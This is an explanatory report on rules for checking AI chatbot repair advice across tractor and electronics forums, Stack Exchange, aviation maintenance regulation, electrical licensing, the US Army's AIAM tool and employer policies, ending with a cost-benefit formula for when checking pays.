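Judging answers by style has some basis, because unedited text often means that the author has not checked it. The method fails when someone rewrites a chatbot's answer in a casual tone without checking the facts, since readers then have even less reason to doubt it. It also penalises people who naturally write long, tidy answers. In the tractor forum thread *There should be a forum rule against AI-generated slop*, members disagreed about whether AI had written a suspected user's posts. One member had checked the information independently and found the posts mostly right, though too long.

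### Vehicles, wiring, electronics and heating

Stack Exchange has separate sites for vehicle maintenance, home improvement and electrical engineering. In February 2024, it announced that a requirement to cite AI-generated answers would become the default on all its sites (Stack Exchange, 2024). This rule does not require anyone to check the answers.

Müller, a member of the electrical engineering site, argued for going much further and deleting any question, answer or comment based mainly on AI text. He reasoned that a chatbot can write false statements in seconds, while an expert needs much longer to refute them. This is a good argument for deleting pasted answers but a weaker one for deleting questions, because a beginner who has received doubtful advice about a circuit badly needs someone to say that it is wrong.

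Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's site for programmers, banned AI content in 2022. According to Techzine, it did so because users expected answers from people, AI could not cite its sources reliably, and anyone who wanted an AI answer could easily get one elsewhere. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported that the ban was still in place when Stack Exchange began testing an Answer Assistant on sites whose moderators had agreed to take part. The assistant's answers stay hidden until members have verified and edited them. This solves the problem of authors who can't check their own posts, but it takes up experts' time, which bans are partly meant to save.

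Electronics forums have mostly discussed disclosure of AI use. EngineerZone (2025), the support forum of the chip maker Analog Devices, requires members to state whether a new question or discussion contains AI-generated material. It also tells members to tick a box if they used AI in a reply, but then says disclosure is not required for replies. Replies should have the clearest rule because they contain most of the advice. On All About Circuits, joeyd999 proposed a disclosure rule in *AI Generated Content*, and another member supported it because beginners could mistake an AI answer for a person's.

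Electricians on Mike Holt's forum customarily cite their sources, which may help more than labeling AI answers. In the thread *Using ChatGBT as a tool*, one member had caught ChatGPT making a mistake about fuse coordination, which means choosing fuses so that only the one nearest a fault blows. In another comment, a member complained that ChatGPT would not give its source, whereas forum members cite "chapter and verse" so that others can read the rule for themselves. A citation can still be wrong, but a reader can look it up without having to decide whether AI wrote the answer.

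### Which rule suits a repair

Home Assistant's unwritten exception works best for software, because someone can run code at home and see whether it works before posting it. Even this check is imperfect, as the early study of ChatGPT's coding answers showed.

Repair answers are harder to test because the broken machine belongs to someone else. The person who posted the fuel-pump answer could not have tried it on the questioner's car, and could only have checked the service documentation for that car or drawn on experience with the same model. *Stop pasting unchecked AI answers in the Homey Community*, on a forum for another home-automation system, tells members never to post a solution they have not tested on their own equipment. Applied strictly to vehicles or boilers, that rule would exclude much good advice from mechanics.

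A ban is better for a forum whose few experts spend their free time correcting pasted AI answers. When a Home Assistant member suggested educating people instead of banning AI, someone replied, "I already have a fulltime job." If a forum has enough knowledgeable members, a checking rule loses fewer good answers than a ban. However, iFixit's rule tells authors to check their answers without asking them to show what they checked. If authors had to name the manual page or say "I have done this on the same model", moderators could question the evidence instead of arguing about writing style. The same requirement could apply to human guesses, which can be just as wrong.

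### People who ask the chatbot first

Neither a ban nor a checking requirement affects a private conversation with a chatbot. A forum can offer a second opinion afterwards, but that opinion is worth little if the member who gives it also asked ChatGPT. This is a strong reason to ban AI answers, or at least to require members to disclose them, even now that many are good.

Forums also need to let people ask about answers they got from chatbots. Home Assistant's moderators said that members could still use ChatGPT in questions, though others might ridicule the result. Müller's proposal would have deleted such questions, turning away people who had sensibly decided to check the advice before acting on it.

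Forums may end up with fewer people to check AI answers. In 2026, the member who started *Turn your AI chats into community knowledge before forums disappear!* reported using Gemini and Claude to solve Home Assistant problems that had previously been too difficult. The member feared that forums would shrink if everyone did this privately, and suggested having the chatbot write up each solution for the forum. Such a post would be more useful than most pasted answers if its author had confirmed that the fix worked, but the working ban on AI answers would exclude it as a reply to someone's question.

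Forums are also adding their own assistants. Renewable Heating Hub's *Wattson has landed!* introduced one for general heat pump questions and directed people with complex or specific problems to the human forum. In *Feedback*, iFixit's Kyle Wiens proposed letting FixBot answer old, unanswered questions. Members mostly welcomed the idea but wanted clear labels and a waiting period, and one wanted to exclude complex, high-risk repairs. The member oldturkey03 worried about FixBot answering easy questions, because new members learn to help by answering them.

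## Checking rules in workshops, aviation, the army and licensed trades

Regulators and employers control much of the work on aircraft, mains wiring and gas appliances. Most of their rules are older than chatbots and don't mention them, but some in effect require a person to confirm an AI answer, against a named source or by a test, before applying it.

### What the manual rule means for a chatbot answer

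The main US federal aviation regulation on how to maintain aircraft dates from 1964. *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the maker's current manual or maintenance instructions, or other methods acceptable to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

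A mechanic can ask a chatbot why an engine runs rough and follow a good suggestion about where to look, but must then find the procedure in the current manual before doing the work. If the chatbot and the manual give different torque figures, the manual's figure applies. The manual must be current because the chatbot's figure may come from an older edition that the maker has since corrected.

The FAA's *AC 120-77A* explains that airlines may put methods other than the manufacturer's into their own manuals if the methods meet a standard acceptable to the FAA. A chatbot's idea could become an approved method this way, but a mechanic on a night shift could not approve it alone.

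The rule is good at stopping invented steps and wrong figures but much weaker against a wrong diagnosis. *Aviation Maintenance Heroes* (2026), a newsletter from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, gives an example in one of the confidential reports it reprints from aviation workers, which NASA does not verify. On one Boeing 767, the brakes on one side had overheated for more than two years, and mechanics had changed the same wheel eight times. Someone had crossed the hydraulic lines of two brakes, so the anti-skid system released the wrong one. A crew found the fault when they repeated the standard test and noticed that testing wheel 3 released the brake on wheel 4.

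No chatbot was involved, and each of those wheel changes could have followed the manual exactly. Section 43.13 also requires the work to leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original one, but a mechanic who thinks the wheel is at fault will believe a new wheel meets that requirement.

Another report in the newsletter describes a better use of the manual. A mechanic had added 1.5 quarts of oil to an engine, and a colleague then left a note saying that it was overfilled and that the mechanic should drain it to a "1-quart low" mark. The mechanic could find no such instruction in the manual, ran the engine for about ten minutes, waited another ten, and read the oil gauge, which showed the correct level. A confident chatbot instruction that cites no source should be checked the same way, against the manual and on the equipment itself.

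Approved documents can mislead people too. An airline employee had less than an hour before departure to decide whether an older navigation unit could replace the one mechanics had removed. The parts catalogue was confusingly worded, and the employee concluded that the older unit could be used. After the aircraft had taken off, further research showed that this unit lacked the latest magnetic data, and the employee arranged for mechanics to replace it at the destination. *Maintenance Safety Tip* (2011), from the FAA's safety outreach team (FAASTeam), warns that manuals can be incomplete or incorrect and that a tired or less experienced mechanic may not notice the problem.

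### Who signs for the work

After maintenance, someone must approve the work before the aircraft flies again. ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair businesses, explains that the person who signs an airline's maintenance release must have the right qualifications and authority. In *Approval for Return to Service* (2025), FAASTeam tells pilots that a mechanic's informal approval is not enough. Under eCFR's *§ 91.403 General*, the owner or operator is primarily responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

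AeroXplorer's *FL Technics CEO on Why AI Can't Replace Human Engineers* describes the checks for a routine tyre change. Before the work, the team consults the maker's manuals, the regulations and the aircraft's records, which can take hours. Afterwards, it signs documents to confirm that the aircraft meets the requirements. Signing gives a named person a strong reason to look for errors, even though a signature does not detect them by itself. Nobody has such a reason when an owner follows a chatbot's advice at home.

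### What aviation regulators have said about AI

The FAA appears to have published no guidance on whether mechanics may use chatbots. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (Notice 1370.52, 2025) binds only the agency's employees and contractors. They must not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, and a person must review everything it produces for validity, accuracy and completeness. An appendix warns that language models often give users no sign that a response is inaccurate. The notice was due to expire on 23 March 2026, so these rules may no longer apply.

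A repair business could adopt the ban on citing AI as an authority almost unchanged. The ban fits section 43.13, because a mechanic could still use a chatbot to find a page but would have to cite the page, not the chatbot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, as a repair chatbot might. However, EASA left generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a further proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

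A strategy document from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lists maintenance among many activities that AI is likely to transform, but this is too general to help a mechanic make decisions.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls for AI in maintenance to be regulated and certified, with humans as the only decision-makers. Certification makes sense for software that decides whether a part is fit to fly, but it seems excessive for a program that finds pages in a manual, as long as the mechanic still has to read the page.

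### Licences for electrical and gas work

Unlike the manual rule, which controls how a job is done, a licence controls who may do it. In Queensland, a licensed electrician could follow a chatbot's instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, but the Bunnings customer could not, however good the instructions were. Britain similarly requires people who install or repair gas appliances for a living to be on the Gas Safe Register.

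Licensing therefore relies on a trained person to notice a chatbot's mistake, but doesn't require anyone to check its answer. *A.I. and Electrical Safety* (Phillips, 2024) shows why the training matters. Phillips, an engineer who helps write electrical safety standards, asked a popular AI program for a short article on testing a transformer safely. The article told readers who couldn't switch the transformer off to check that there was no voltage before touching it with a probe, but a transformer that is still on will have voltage. Phillips thought the article would seem authoritative to someone with limited knowledge. Models have improved greatly since then, but a reader who can't spot this contradiction is unlikely to spot a subtler one.

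Employers can set narrower limits than the law. At Northwestern University in the United States, the *Electrical Safety Program* (2026) requires electricians to be qualified for the particular task. The *Electrical Safety Program* at California State University, Fullerton counts troubleshooting as electrical work, along with tightening and disconnecting. A good chatbot often requests a measurement before it names a fault. Under Fullerton's definition, a caretaker who opens a panel to take a voltage reading for the chatbot is doing electrical work, even without repairing anything.

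Some trainees have to check AI answers as part of their course. The Technical College System of Georgia's *Electronics Technology AI Guardrails Supplement* (2026), a guide for instructors, requires students who use AI to solve a circuit problem to also submit a hand calculation or a result from dedicated engineering software. In another exercise, AI proposes a list of materials or a workflow, and students compare it with the US electrical code or workplace safety standards, earning marks for finding violations. Both exercises are useful because students have to get the answer from a source other than the chatbot.

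Inside Retail recommends that shops log and audit their chatbots' conversations with customers. This could reveal where a chatbot has given instructions for work that requires a licence, before a customer complains.

### The US Army's maintenance assistant

The best-described checking procedure built around a repair chatbot belongs to the US Army. Its Communications-Electronics Command developed a tool called Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance, or AIAM. Two Army articles, Chmielewski and Murphy (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing*, and Chmielewski (2026), in *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*, describe how it works:

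1. The soldier enters the equipment's national stock number, which identifies the type of item.
2. The soldier describes the problem. Something as brief as "screen broke" is enough to start.
3. The tool relates the description to the technical manual for that equipment.
4. It lists the diagnostic and repair steps that the soldier should take.
5. If these don't solve the problem, the tool sends the case to a logistics assistance representative, a human specialist who can read its full history and tries to solve it remotely.
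6. If remote help fails, someone has to come in person.

The stock number addresses a common cause of bad advice, which is giving an answer for a similar machine. The referral is also much better than a chatbot's usual suggestion to call a professional, because the specialist receives the whole conversation, so the soldier doesn't have to start again.

In the six-day trial in 2025, a support battalion used the tool on mobile generators and two military computer systems. Chmielewski and Murphy report that soldiers' feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that the developers fixed every bug they noticed within 24 hours and added 22 features. A warrant officer on the project said the tool let soldiers return equipment to full working order faster than traditional methods did.

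All of this comes from the Army, and Murphy is the tool's lead developer. The article does not give the number of faults, the share that soldiers fixed, the time saved or the number of wrong steps. The developers also changed the tool between test days, so a success rate would not have described a single version. The trial shows that soldiers liked the tool and could use it, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the tool was right.

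The Army went ahead anyway, and in March Chmielewski (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* that the tool was opening to the other armed services. By July, Chmielewski was writing that human oversight keeps it "100 percent accurate", but gave no data.

That claim is hard to believe. According to the same article, the team uses a dashboard, which itself relies on a language model, to rank the problems that users flag. The most notable are errors and omissions in the technical manuals the tool draws on, and some of those manuals may be decades old. The human oversight also seems to cover the loading of new manuals, not each answer. Still, collecting errors in the manuals is one of the project's best ideas, because correcting a page helps every later reader, including those who never use the chatbot.

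The referral step begins only when the tool can't resolve the problem, so a soldier who receives a plausible but wrong step will probably carry it out before reaching a specialist. On a generator, that could be dangerous. A feature in development, called Battleshort, would let soldiers in combat skip the chatbot and go directly to a specialist. The same option would make sense for hazardous repairs in peacetime.

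### A search tool for approved aircraft manuals

Frontline, a commercial tool from the US company webAI, has a narrower purpose than the Army's assistant. It searches an organisation's approved manuals and shows its answer beside the original page, according to Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes*. It runs on an iPad without an internet connection, so it works where coverage is poor and keeps the documents on the device.

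The company says that Frontline cut the time spent searching for documentation during one engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes. AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026) also reported the figure in August. The manuals had about 34,000 pages, and searches returned results in less than two seconds. The saving does not include the physical work of changing the engine. Maintworld notes that the result came from an unnamed European operator and that nobody has verified it independently.

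More importantly, the reports omit how often Frontline found the right page. Ha and colleagues' assistant missed the right page for about one question in 15, with a manual of only 961 pages. A collection 35 times as large would probably contain more pages that look alike.

Even so, Frontline, the narrower tool, is safer for an experienced technician. Someone changing an engine already knows the job and can tell when a page describes the wrong procedure. A soldier who types "screen broke" doesn't know the cause and depends on the tool to choose the steps. The Army's assistant therefore needs its human specialists much more than Frontline does.

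Airlines already use similar searches. In Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI’s Potential, Limits For MRO* (MRO means maintenance, repair and overhaul), a manager at Delta's maintenance division says that AI helps technicians find information faster. Ryan Kee of the regional airline CommuteAir worries about technicians who have only ever received answers from a tool, and asks how they would know that the information was wrong.

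This is a serious objection, because every rule in aviation assumes that readers understand what they read. One solution is to have the assistant question the technician. *AI can help the automotive technician shortage with learning* (Lapolla, 2026) describes a newer car mechanic learning to test how well an engine cylinder holds pressure. The AI draws on approved instructions, then has the mechanic interpret the results. Lapolla is promoting a training course based on this idea and gives no trial results, but the approach would at least make the mechanic practise the judgment that checking requires.

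### Employers' bans and review rules

Employers' documented bans on chatbots have little to do with bad repair advice. Limbach, an American building-services contractor with 1,400 employees, blocked generative AI until 2025. Its chief information officer, Christos Ruci, feared that data would leak (Kell, 2025, *Why Limbach’s CIO didn’t allow the company’s 1,400 employees to use gen*). GE Aerospace built an in-house chatbot for its 52,000 employees after worrying that company secrets could end up in the public version of ChatGPT.

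There appears to be no well-documented case of an employer banning chatbots for troubleshooting because their answers were wrong. Some companies may have such bans without publishing them, and a workshop owner who tells apprentices not to use ChatGPT leaves no record.

The reason for a ban matters because leaked secrets and wrong advice need different remedies. A private chatbot keeps trade secrets inside the company, but it can recommend the wrong part just as confidently as a public one. Confidentiality rules can also make the advice worse. When Kell described Limbach's policy, staff still could not give AI any customer data, including anything about building projects. A technician who follows such a rule has to leave out details about the building that the chatbot needs for a diagnosis.

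NAED's *AI Usage Policy Training and Governance*, guidance for electrical distributors, distinguishes between approving a tool and approving every use of it. Using an approved tool does not make a high-risk task safe. Limits on data and requirements for review are separate questions.

The published review rules are general. Inline Electric, an electrical supplier, tells staff to check the facts, numbers, units, products and assumptions in AI output before using it. Someone must also review anything AI helps create for a customer. The rule doesn't name a source to check against, so an employee could follow it by rereading the answer without opening the manufacturer's data sheet.

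### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, so a workshop needs a way to decide. Let p be the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if someone applies the wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The check is therefore worthwhile when

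p × d × L > c.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, a mistake costs $1,500, and the check costs $10 of a mechanic's time. On average, the check prevents $135 in losses (0.1 × 0.9 × $1,500), far more than it costs. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, it would still prevent $13.50 in losses, so better models will not remove the need to check expensive work. If one answer in ten is wrong but a mistake costs only $50, the check prevents $4.50 in losses, and the mechanic can reasonably skip it.

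The formula leaves out false alarms. If the check rejects 10% of correct answers, and each rejection wastes $200, false alarms cost another 0.9 × 0.1 × $200 = $18. This lowers the net benefit from $125 to $107, a difference that hardly matters here but could for a cheap repair.

A tool like Frontline is valuable mainly because it lowers c, the cost of checking. A check that saves $135 is not worth making if finding the right page takes two hours and costs $200, but it clearly is if finding the page takes a few minutes.

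The formula also helps explain why aviation doesn't let mechanics decide whether to check. A failed part can kill passengers, but the mechanic has to spend the time checking. Someone who is short of time and won't suffer the loss has a reason to skip a check that is plainly worthwhile for everyone else.

### Checks that catch very little

People are most likely to misjudge d. A second chatbot works from the same description as the first and probably learned from many of the same forum threads, so asking it is less of a second opinion than it seems. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often a second chatbot catches a repair error, so the table assumes 20%.

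A link to the manual can be even weaker, because it exposes fabrications but not forced mappings. In the flowchart test by Gil de Avalle and colleagues, only about 5% to 18% of these two kinds of error were fabrications, depending on the model. The table uses the lower figure, with the same 10% chance of error and $1,500 loss as before. The costs are illustrative.

| Check | Chance of catching an error | Cost of the check | Expected saving | Expected loss that remains |
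|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the suspected part | 0.9 | $10 | $135 | $15 |
| Ask a second chatbot | 0.2 | $1 | $30 | $120 |
| Confirm that the linked step exists | 0.05 | $2 | $7.50 | $142.50 |

All three checks pass the formula because the weak ones are so cheap. But a mechanic who has made a weak check may skip the strong one. If the second chatbot always agrees when the first is right, its agreement lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 8%, and testing the part would still save about $110.

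A check is also useless if the reference is wrong. Phillips questioned a writer about incorrect statements on US workplace safety rules, and the writer replied that the statements came from the regulator's website. The site's address contained the regulator's initials, but the site did not belong to the regulator. Someone else had used an online app to calculate the heat of an electrical explosion and got a result in the thousands of calories per square centimetre. Phillips calculated about 10 from the same data, but the person insisted the app must be correct.

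The linked page is far more useful if the mechanic reads the step before the recommended one and takes any measurement that step calls for before ordering a part.
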